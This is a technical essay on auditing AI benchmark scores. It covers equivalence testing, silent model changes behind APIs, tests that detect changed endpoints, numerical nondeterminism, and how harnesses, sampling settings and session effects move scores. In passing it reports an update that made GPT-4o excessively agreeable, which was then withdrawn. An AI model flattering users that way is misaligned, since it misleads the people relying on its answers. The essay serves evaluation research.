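TOST compares averages, so two systems can pass it even if their scores differ in spread or shape. To show that the whole distributions are close, the auditor needs to measure the distance between them, using a metric such as energy distance, and show that an upper confidence limit for that distance falls below a margin.

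Chen, Meintanis and Zhu (2021), in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function*, developed a test of this kind. They estimate the weighted squared distance between two characteristic functions, add 1.645 standard errors, and conclude that the distributions are equivalent if the total is below the margin. They also tried a version based on energy distance. Their simulations used 100 to 300 observations in each sample, far more than most AI evaluations have.

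The standard error in this test relies on the estimated distance following a bell curve, which stops being true as the real distance approaches zero. Liu and Gandy found that with small margins such tests declare equivalence too often. Their alternative resamples each set of observations to estimate how far it might lie from the distribution it came from. It declares equivalence only if the observed distance plus an allowance for both sampling errors is below the margin. This method wrongly declares equivalence less often, but it is also less likely to detect equivalence that is real. They tested it on simulated bell curves and images of handwritten digits, and left energy distance for future work.

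Nobody seems to have applied either method to benchmark scores. The closest work on language models is an experiment in *Active Neural Matter* (2026), which bounds the distance between one model's full output distributions when it receives different versions of its earlier history. It fixes the margin and the number of calls (64 per condition) in advance, but it compares individual answers rather than scores from whole benchmark runs.

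The number of runs needed might not be the main obstacle. Suppose the margin is the energy distance that would result if every score fell by 2 points. For bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rough calculation suggests that Liu and Gandy's method would need about 25 runs in each group, compared with 10 for comparing averages alone.

Interpreting the margin is harder. That 2-point drop corresponds to a squared energy distance of 1.4 points. An agent that scores zero in one run out of ten, and is otherwise unchanged, has a squared distance of only 0.67 points from the original, so it would count as equivalent even though its average is 3.4 points lower.

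Results are easier to interpret when each feature that matters has its own margin. With 10 runs per side, an auditor could show that the averages differ by less than 2 points. Showing that σ has not risen or fallen by a factor of 1.5 would take about 54 runs per side if scores are normally distributed. To rule out a collapse rate of one in ten or more at the 5% level, the auditor would need 29 reruns with no collapses.

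## When the model behind an API changes

If an auditor's reruns score significantly lower than the reported runs, the two sets of scores probably come from different distributions. To conclude that the report was wrong, the auditor must also assume that both teams measured the same model, served and scored in the same way. We call this assumption the fixed-model premise.

Let w be the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), g the benchmark and its scoring, and s everything else that affects the answers, such as hidden instructions, sampling settings, safety filters, hardware and agent software. Each combination (w, s, g) has its own distribution of run-level scores. The premise is that all reported runs and reruns used the same (w, s, g).

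### What a rejection counts against

An auditor who blames the report is relying on this argument:

1. If the report is accurate, the fixed-model premise holds and the runs meet the test's own assumptions, then the reported runs and the reruns share one distribution.
2. They do not share one distribution, because the test rejected that hypothesis.
3. So the report is inaccurate.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because even if the rejection is not a false alarm, steps 1 and 2 imply only that at least one of the three conditions in step 1 is false. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) makes the same point about hosted models that can change while keeping their names. Someone who fails to replicate a result on such a model can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, the method differed or the system changed.

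Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of reports overstate a score by two points, 10% of systems have become two points worse since their reports, and the other 85% of cases have neither problem. A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate would reject in about 16% of audits. About a quarter of those rejections would involve an overstated report, about half would involve a system that got worse, and the rest would be false alarms.

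Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA scores with its own, described earlier, produced no rejections, but a rejection would have been hard to interpret. Mistral had published no score for Mistral Large, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that Mistral endorsed. A rejection for that model could have come from the evaluator's setup, Epoch's setup or a change in the model.

A match doesn't prove the premise either. If a developer overstates a score by two points and then improves the model by two points, the reruns will match the reported score.

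### Names, versions, weights and served systems

People use "the model" to mean several things, and some of them can change while others stay the same.

| What a report identifies | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A name | deepseek-chat | The version that the name points to |
| A dated version | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | The serving setup, and possibly the weights, which outsiders can't inspect |
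| A set of weights | A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b | Numerical precision, hidden instructions, settings, hardware |
| A served system | Weights and serving setup at one moment | Nothing |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about these differences. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine developers offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the current system is the one described in its safety evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" without specifying which dated API version produced them. One person scored the developers from public documents, and a co-author then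 checked the evidence.

Confusing a model's name with its version has led to false claims about silent changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, and says this happened "without any version change". But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the 2023 study compared explicitly different versions.

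A dated model version doesn't guarantee a fixed serving setup. Each answer from OpenAI's older API comes with a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months in 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. The four dated versions among them each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any version's answers.

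These codes may overstate the instability. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what they mean, and two configurations with different codes might produce the same distribution of answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored one of the same dated versions, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for about six months in 2025 and detected no change in its outputs. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts, so they could have missed constant rotation among slightly different servers.

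The same weights can also score differently at different hosts. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner relays benchmark results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond when hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service than at the leading host. Bedrock later improved, so an auditor who ran the benchmark there before and after the improvement could have got different results.

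### Comparing outputs instead of scores

An auditor can check part of the premise by comparing what two systems write. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for Meta's open-weight Llama models. They asked each system to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten completions per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. Their test statistic is a maximum mean discrepancy whose kernel counts the positions where two completions have the same token.

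To measure the test's power, the researchers applied it to altered copies of five models. Some copies stored the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, and others added a hidden statistical watermark to the text they generated. The median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from the full 32-bit version.

A study in summer 2024 tested 31 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) at nine companies. The test flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the official weights. It flagged 11. The false alarm rate was at most 1% per endpoint, so if all 31 had been faithful, the expected number of flags would have been at most about 0.3. Some endpoints differed from the official weights by as much as a different model would.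 Each test on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar. These results are more than two years old and don't show how the companies serve models now.

#### Tracking probabilities over time

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the single token the model chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods, average each token's log probability within a period, and apply a permutation test to the differences between the two periods' averages.

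They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. They scored each method by its AUC, which here is the chance that a test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions, compared question by question | 0.878 | $332 |
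| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log probabilities could reveal a single step of additional training, but on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains only part of this share. Assuming the closed models were those served by OpenAI, xAI and Azure, there were about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.3 for closed ones. A hosted model can therefore change even when anyone can download its weights and build a reference from them.

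Across all endpoints, the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing in the six months between a report and its reruns. The rate varied a lot between providers, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. That is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year, or about a 20% chance of a change in six months.

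Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The threshold was strict, requiring a shift to exceed its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

#### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

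In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the text of the answers. They use prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the rounding errors described earlier make the model alternate between the two. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

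The method finds these prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and each later check collects three new answers to each prompt. One prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time. It will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,024 checks.

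On altered copies of nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found lasting changes on eight within 23 days. Together AI's public log confirmed that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

#### Evidence that accumulates

A monitor that runs a separate test every few hours will eventually raise a false alarm, for the same reason that an auditor who keeps adding reruns will. Limiting false alarms without detecting real changes too late is a classical statistical problem called change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

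*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence instead. In each round, it sends 800 short requests and compares the answers with a baseline, using energy distance and a permutation test. It converts the p-values into e-values, which work like the winnings of the gambler described earlier, so an operator can check the total at any time. In controlled trials, the monitor detected a different model, a new version, lower precision and new serving software at the first opportunity. It took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

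The guarantee against false alarms holds only if each new p-value is valid whatever the earlier ones were. Every round uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could make all the later p-values too small. Leshin and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. In November 2025, their monitor flagged one host of the model Kimi K2 in nearly every round but never flagged the model's own developer. If the flags were correct, the flagged host had no single score distribution for an auditor to reproduce.

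#### What counts as a false accusation

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test services that resell access to AI models. They ask each of five multiple-choice questions 50 times, such as which number to pick at random, and compare the answers with stored ones from the official API. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test reliably detected substitutions among 16 models, but it sometimes flagged a mismatch when only the model's configuration had changed.

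Hidden instructions from the provider cause the same problem. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added such instructions to unchanged models, and model equality testing rejected equality 67% of the time. The paper's own test, which compares models' choices among equivalent software tools, rejected it 7% of the time and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

Wang and colleagues count these rejections as false accusations, which is right when testing whether a provider substituted another model. But an auditor trying to reproduce a score should prefer a test that responds to hidden instructions, because they can change the score and so violate the fixed-model premise even if the weights are identical.

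All these methods also need a reference from the right time. With open weights, an auditor can create one at any time by running the model. For a closed model, the official API can serve as the reference for checking a reseller, but an auditor can't use today's API alone to tell whether the developer has changed the model since publishing its score. Developers could make that check possible by publishing a few hundred answers to fixed prompts, collected on the same days as the reported runs.

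### Why scores miss changes, and why some changes don't matter

A benchmark scores each answer only as right or wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise answers "16". After an update, it is still correct 60% of the time but otherwise answers "18". Because its solve probability hasn't changed, no number of benchmark runs could detect the update from the scores. Comparing the answers themselves would usually be enough, with ten from each version.

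*Model Equality Testing* reports that two altered versions of Llama-3.1 8B both solved fewer than 10% of HumanEval's programming problems, but one wrote plausible but incorrect code while the other wrote nonsense. Across pairs of endpoints and altered models, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

Changes that do affect accuracy also take a lot of computation to detect from scores. Detecting a one-point drop in the DeepSWE-preview agent's average takes 36 runs a side, or 18,000 attempts at long programming tasks, while model equality testing uses 250 short completions a side.

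Comparing results item by item, as described earlier, recovers some of the lost information, which helps explain why the algebra questions did well in the table above. But they may not always outperform model equality testing. In the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues, which included subtler changes and a range of budgets, the algebra questions were worse than model equality testing at detecting additional training.

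Conversely, a detected change doesn't necessarily affect the model's abilities or its score. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. In another case, the provider Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

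After a detector flags a possible model change, the auditor can use an equivalence test to check whether the score has moved by more than a meaningful margin. If it hasn't, the published figure is still a good guide to the current system. If it has, the model change is a likely explanation, and the original report may still have been accurate.

### Providers' accounts of serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made its Claude models perform worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality outputs too often. At its peak, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes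 that complaints at first looked like normal variation.

Anthropic normally checked its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of users, but took weeks to find the faults. A rough calculation shows why benchmarks can miss an intermittent fault. Suppose each benchmark item takes one request, and the fault halves the chance of success on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests at its peak, a model that normally scores 34.4% will score about 2.8 points lower. With a σ of 1.5 points, detecting this drop takes five runs before the fault begins and five during its peak. If the fault affects 1% of requests, the drop is 0.17 points and detecting it takes about 1,200 of each.

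Providers' incident logs can help an auditor explain a low score. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records that the company had deployed fixes for three faults by September 12. Reruns from the weeks before that may have measured a faulty system, so the auditor should repeat them.

A second series of problems, in spring 2026, affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

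- On March 4, the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding. It removed this on April 20.

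Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The reasoning bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so rerunning a benchmark that works through its tasks without a break could never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

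An auditor who ran Claude Code with its default settings on March 1 and again on March 10 would have measured two different systems with the same model name. A change detector run on the API would have missed the difference, because neither the model nor the way Anthropic served it had changed. A report on an agent therefore needs to record the version of the agent software and every default setting, as well as the model version.

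### Retired models

When a provider retires a closed model, outsiders may be unable to rerun it. In that case, they can neither confirm nor refute a published score by rerunning the benchmark. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within four days without changing the model's name. Nobody outside the company can now reproduce a score measured on that version.

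Retirement dates can differ between hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10. Cohere withdrew a version of its Command R model 11 months before Bedrock's listed end date. An auditor can use the remaining host for reruns, but it may use different filters or hardware, so a lower score there is weaker evidence against the report.

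A retired model's name may also continue to work. Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a new model, and Groq, another host, has a similar policy for some older Llama models. An auditor who doesn't read the provider's change log could report that a score didn't reproduce without having tested the model that produced it.

Open weights avoid most of these problems because anyone who kept a copy can still run the same model. Replicate, a hosting company, also keeps old versions of models available through an API, and identifies each by a hash, a code calculated from the version's contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later request exactly the same version.

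If no copy of the original model remains, an auditor can examine only the records. If these include the model's original answers, the auditor can rescore them to find grading mistakes. If they include the results on each item for every run, the auditor can also check whether total scores vary between runs as much as would be expected from the item results. Neither check can show that the answers came from the named model, or that the developer published every run.

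## Changes in hardware, sampling settings and test conditions

Changes in hardware, sampling settings, resource limits or grading can alter the results of reruns even when the model's weights stay the same. Some of these changes only produce a new sample from the same distribution. Others change the model's chance of solving the items, which can make an accurate report look wrong.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

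Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. BF16, a number format common in language models, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP32, which takes twice the memory, keeps about seven.

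Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced how such errors reach the text of an answer:

1. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The model's calculations add up long lists of numbers. With a large batch, each core of the chip adds up whole lists. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each list between several cores and then combines their subtotals. This changes the order of addition.
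3. The totals come out slightly different, and so do the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
4. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, they can swap places.
5. The model takes its own earlier tokens as input when it chooses each later one, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a swap at temperature zero. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it continued with "know". In another, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so it continued with "have".

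Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

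Yuan and colleagues, among others, attribute the variation to processor threads running in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time. If the lab is right, an auditor who has a machine to themselves and always sends the same batches can get identical answers, while a customer of a busy API usually can't.

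Fixing the order of addition slows the server. In the lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Neither method guarantees the same answers on different hardware or software versions.

### Rounding mostly produces fresh draws

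Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With BF16 precision, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on a 500-problem mathematics benchmark differed between setups, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

On the 30 problems of the AIME'24 mathematics competition, this model's BF16 scores had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups. For 30 independent problems, the binomial formula gives a maximum standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the hardware therefore varied the score about as much as resampling every answer would have.

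Auditors who try to remove randomness from their runs can get a misleadingly small p-value. On a perfectly repeatable setup, ten runs at temperature zero give the same score ten times. If the developer's and auditor's setups are both perfectly repeatable but their scores differ because of numerical rounding, a permutation test on ten runs per side gives the smallest p-value it can, 2/184,756, although each side really has only one observation. The same happens at higher temperatures if every run uses the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, so each run needs its own seed.

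Rounding errors have no obvious tendency to make answers worse, and there is only weak evidence that they add much to the usual variation. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at temperature 0.7 on six setups. On the 500-problem benchmark, the standard deviation of four-run averages across setups was 0.3 to 0.6 points with BF16 and 0.03 to 0.33 points with FP32. The researchers conclude that evaluations using BF16 may need substantially more runs.

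However, the setups probably shared their random seeds. For one model, the FP32 average over 64 runs of AIME'24 was identical on all six setups, which would be extremely unlikely with separate random draws. The FP32 runs may have repeated the same draws, while rounding in BF16 produced new ones. Auditors who use fresh seeds get that variation anyway. If σ is 1 point for single runs, averages of four runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points from sampling alone.

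Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured harmless differences token by token. They fed text generated by one setup to a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, and checked whether the copy would have chosen the same token at each position. The copy matched more than 98% of the tokens. Even so, long answers rarely stay identical. If each token has an independent 1% chance of differing, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of matching completely.

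Harmless differences between setups can be large enough to hide changes that matter. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between two types of GPU made it hard to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 with their main measure, although other measures did detect it. One correct implementation of this model differed from the reference about as much as a version that stored part of its working memory at lower precision. The researchers left that implementation out of their main set of acceptable setups, but note that users must decide which differences to tolerate. For a benchmark score, an auditor can make that decision by choosing the margin of an equivalence test.

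### Sampling settings

Changing the temperature can change the average score far more than rounding does. The table compares the average scores and run-to-run standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured at each model's recommended temperature and at zero.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
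| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. Devstral-2's score barely changed, but its recommended temperature was already close to zero, so the comparison doesn't show that its score would be equally stable at a temperature of 1.0.

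Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the run-to-run standard deviation in any of the six rows. It only made the runs diverge later. With nano-agent, two DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5, which is still very early in a long programming task. An auditor who chose temperature zero to make the reruns more consistent would have got 19.2% instead of the reported 34.4%.

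The limit on answer length also affects scores, because a model that runs out of tokens before it finishes usually gets no credit. In temperature-zero tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the same AIME'24 problem varied in length across setups, with a typical standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so rounding could sometimes affect whether the model finished.

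Published results rarely include sampling settings. Reuel and colleagues found 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, of which 202 lacked the temperature, the token limit or both. Three organisations had reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% on the site LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, a gap of 14.2 points, or 71 problems. If the problems are independent, the difference between two single runs with those averages has a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The organisations probably used different settings, prompts or grading rules, but readers can't tell which without those details.

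Developers' reports were the least complete. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and a third party, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the third parties gave 16.6% of them on average. For agent benchmarks, no result included limits on the agent, such as time or number of steps.

Some large gaps have causes other than the settings. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the same database lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2". That name covers models of several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

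### Harnesses, resource limits and graders

The harness can affect scores even more than the temperature does. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym on the same tasks, a difference of 28.6 points. Nano-agent allowed up to 500 tool calls per task and R2E-Gym only 100, which may account for part of the gap. The harness also changed Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview, which was 0.5 points with R2E-Gym and 32.1 with nano-agent.

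Changing one component of a harness can have a large effect on scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an experiment on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which a researcher changed only how the harness managed the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

Agents also need memory and processing power for the programs they run. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, measured how much these resources affect results in tests at Anthropic. The tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. Each task comes with recommended amounts of both resources. Segato's team compared six setups, from one that treated the recommended amounts as strict limits to one with no limits, and kept the model, harness and tasks the same.

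| Resource limit | Tasks with infrastructure errors |
|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% |
| No limit | 0.5% |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but did not significantly change the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of that gain must have come from something else. Segato's explanation is that agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The unlimited setup scored 6 points higher than the strictest one.

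The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. This increase is about equal to σ for the DeepSWE-preview agent, so a single pair of runs would not be enough to detect it.

Benchmark tasks can change without anyone editing them. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) had fixed most of the software for version 2.0 in advance, but some tasks also relied on material from the internet, which later changed for nine of the 89 tasks. In version 2.1, the team repaired these and 19 others, some of which had too little memory or time, or instructions that didn't match their tests. Accuracy for Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1% from version 2.0 to version 2.1.

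Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench users have been able to tell from the version number how to treat older results. If the first digit changes, for example because a task or a memory limit is different, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work. If only the third changes, old results remain valid.

Graders that use a language model can change like any other model behind an API. If an updated grader rejects one in ten of the answers the old one accepted, a score of 34.4% falls to 31.0% although the tested system is the same. An auditor can check for this by running the developer's saved answers through the current grader. Because the answers are identical, any difference in score beyond the grader's usual randomness comes from a change in the grader. This check is impossible if the developer published only scores.

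### Why more reruns can make false alarms more likely

A session effect is a shift shared by all runs made in one period or on one installation. Busy servers, a slow network or a machine with little memory could all cause one. Suppose session effects have a standard deviation of τ, and runs within a session vary around their shared level with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n runs from one session then has a variance of

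τ² + σ²/n.

Adding runs to the session reduces only the second term. If the reported runs come from one session and the reruns from another, the gap between their averages has a variance of 2τ² + 2σ²/n. A standard test allows only for 2σ²/n, because it estimates the variation from the spread within each group, and a shift shared by the whole group doesn't affect that spread. The gap's true standard deviation is therefore larger than the test assumes by a factor of

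√(1 + nτ²/σ²).

With a σ of 1.5 points, a τ of 0.5 points and ten runs in each session, the true standard error is 1.45 times the one the test uses. The test therefore rejects at 1.35 true standard errors instead of 1.96. For a normal variable, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 18%.

| Runs in each of two sessions | False alarm rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 18% |
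| 20 | 27% |
| 50 | 44% |
| 200 | 68% |

The rate approaches 100% as the number of runs grows, because the test becomes precise enough to detect any difference between the sessions. Permutation tests and tests based on characteristic functions have the same problem.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day but hasn't measured by how much. An effect of this size would be easy to overlook, because ten runs made in separate sessions would have a standard deviation of 1.58 points, compared with 1.50 for ten runs in one session.

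Correcting the standard error would restore the 5% rate but reduce the test's power. With one session per side, the standard error of the gap would be at least √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 points, however many runs each session included. The smallest difference the test could detect with 80% power would therefore be 2.0 points. The auditor would also have to know τ, which nobody can estimate from one session per side.

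### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Suppose ten reported runs average 34.4% and ten reruns average 31.4%. With the values above, the 3-point gap is 3.1 true standard errors, so session effects alone are unlikely to explain it. The auditor used a newer harness and a lower memory limit, and the provider may have changed the model since the report. Several experimental designs can help narrow down the cause.

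#### Spread runs over days and machines

If the auditor makes each rerun on a different day and machine, session effects become part of the ordinary variation between runs. Standard tests are then valid, provided that the developer spread out the reported runs too. Detecting a 2-point difference this way takes only one more run per side, 10 instead of 9.

Spreading reruns across days and machines prevents one bad day or machine from looking like a lasting change. It can't identify a cause that affects every rerun, such as a lower memory limit. It also can't correct for the report's runs all coming from one session. If the report has ten such runs, the smallest difference the auditor can detect with 80% power is about 1.9 points, however many days the reruns cover.

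#### Count sessions as the unit

An auditor who can't start a new session for every run can average the runs within each session and test the averages. With two runs per session, detecting a 2-point difference takes about six sessions per side if σ and τ are known. As with single runs, a permutation test needs at least four sessions per side.

This design shows whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between sessions, but not what caused it. The sessions must be independent. Two batches run on the same afternoon may share the same busy server, in which case they should count as one session.

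#### Alternate with a reference model

The developer and the auditor can each alternate runs of the tested system with runs of a reference model whose weights they have saved. If both systems score 3 points lower in the auditor's runs, the cause is probably something they share, such as the harness, the machines or the grader. If only the tested system scores lower, these shared conditions are less likely to be the cause.

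Comparing the gap between the tested model and a reference model, instead of the tested model's average alone, doubles the variance. If both models have the same σ, the auditor and the developer each need 18 runs of each model instead of 9 to detect a 2-point difference. The developer must also have published the reference model's scores from the time of the original runs.

A reference model can't reveal a fault that affects only the tested system's provider. It can also mislead if a change affects the two models unequally. Segato describes a task for which some models begin by installing large data-analysis packages, although writing the calculations directly would use much less memory. A stricter memory limit would hurt models that install the packages but might not affect a reference model that writes its own calculations.

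#### Run the original setup beside the new one

If the original harness and settings are available, the auditor can run them alongside the new ones. If the original setup now averages 34.1% and the new one 31.4%, the change of setup accounts for 2.7 points of the 3-point gap, and the remaining 0.3 is well within chance variation. If the original setup also averages 31.4%, the new harness and memory limit did not cause the gap. The auditor still can't tell whether the model has become worse or the reported score was too high, and needs the methods for detecting model changes described earlier.

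Running both setups in every session also lets the auditor subtract one score from the other, which cancels out any session effect that affects both equally. If the new setup does worse in all six sessions, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03. Five sessions can't reach the 5% level with this test.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a similar design in their main experiment. Every machine ran every pairing of agent and model, so a slow machine couldn't make one pairing look worse than another. Their comparison with a larger model was weaker because they had run the smaller model a day earlier. The larger model's advantage of 0.0091 in AUC could include a difference between the two days, which their check for drift within the larger model's runs couldn't have detected.

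Rerunning a benchmark with its original files may not reproduce the original test conditions. Nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 use internet material that has changed, so an auditor who reran them with the original files would still get the changed material.

#### Change one condition at a time

Once the auditor knows that the setup caused the difference in scores, they can change only the harness or only the memory limit to see which of them matters. The result applies only while the other conditions stay the same, because conditions can interact.

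The DeepSWE-preview scores in the temperature table show such an interaction. Switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym raised the average by 3.0 points at temperature 1.0 but lowered it by 1.2 points at temperature zero. The two effects differ by 4.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An auditor who tested the harnesses only at temperature zero would have concluded that R2E-Gym slightly lowers this model's scores, although it raises them at the recommended temperature.

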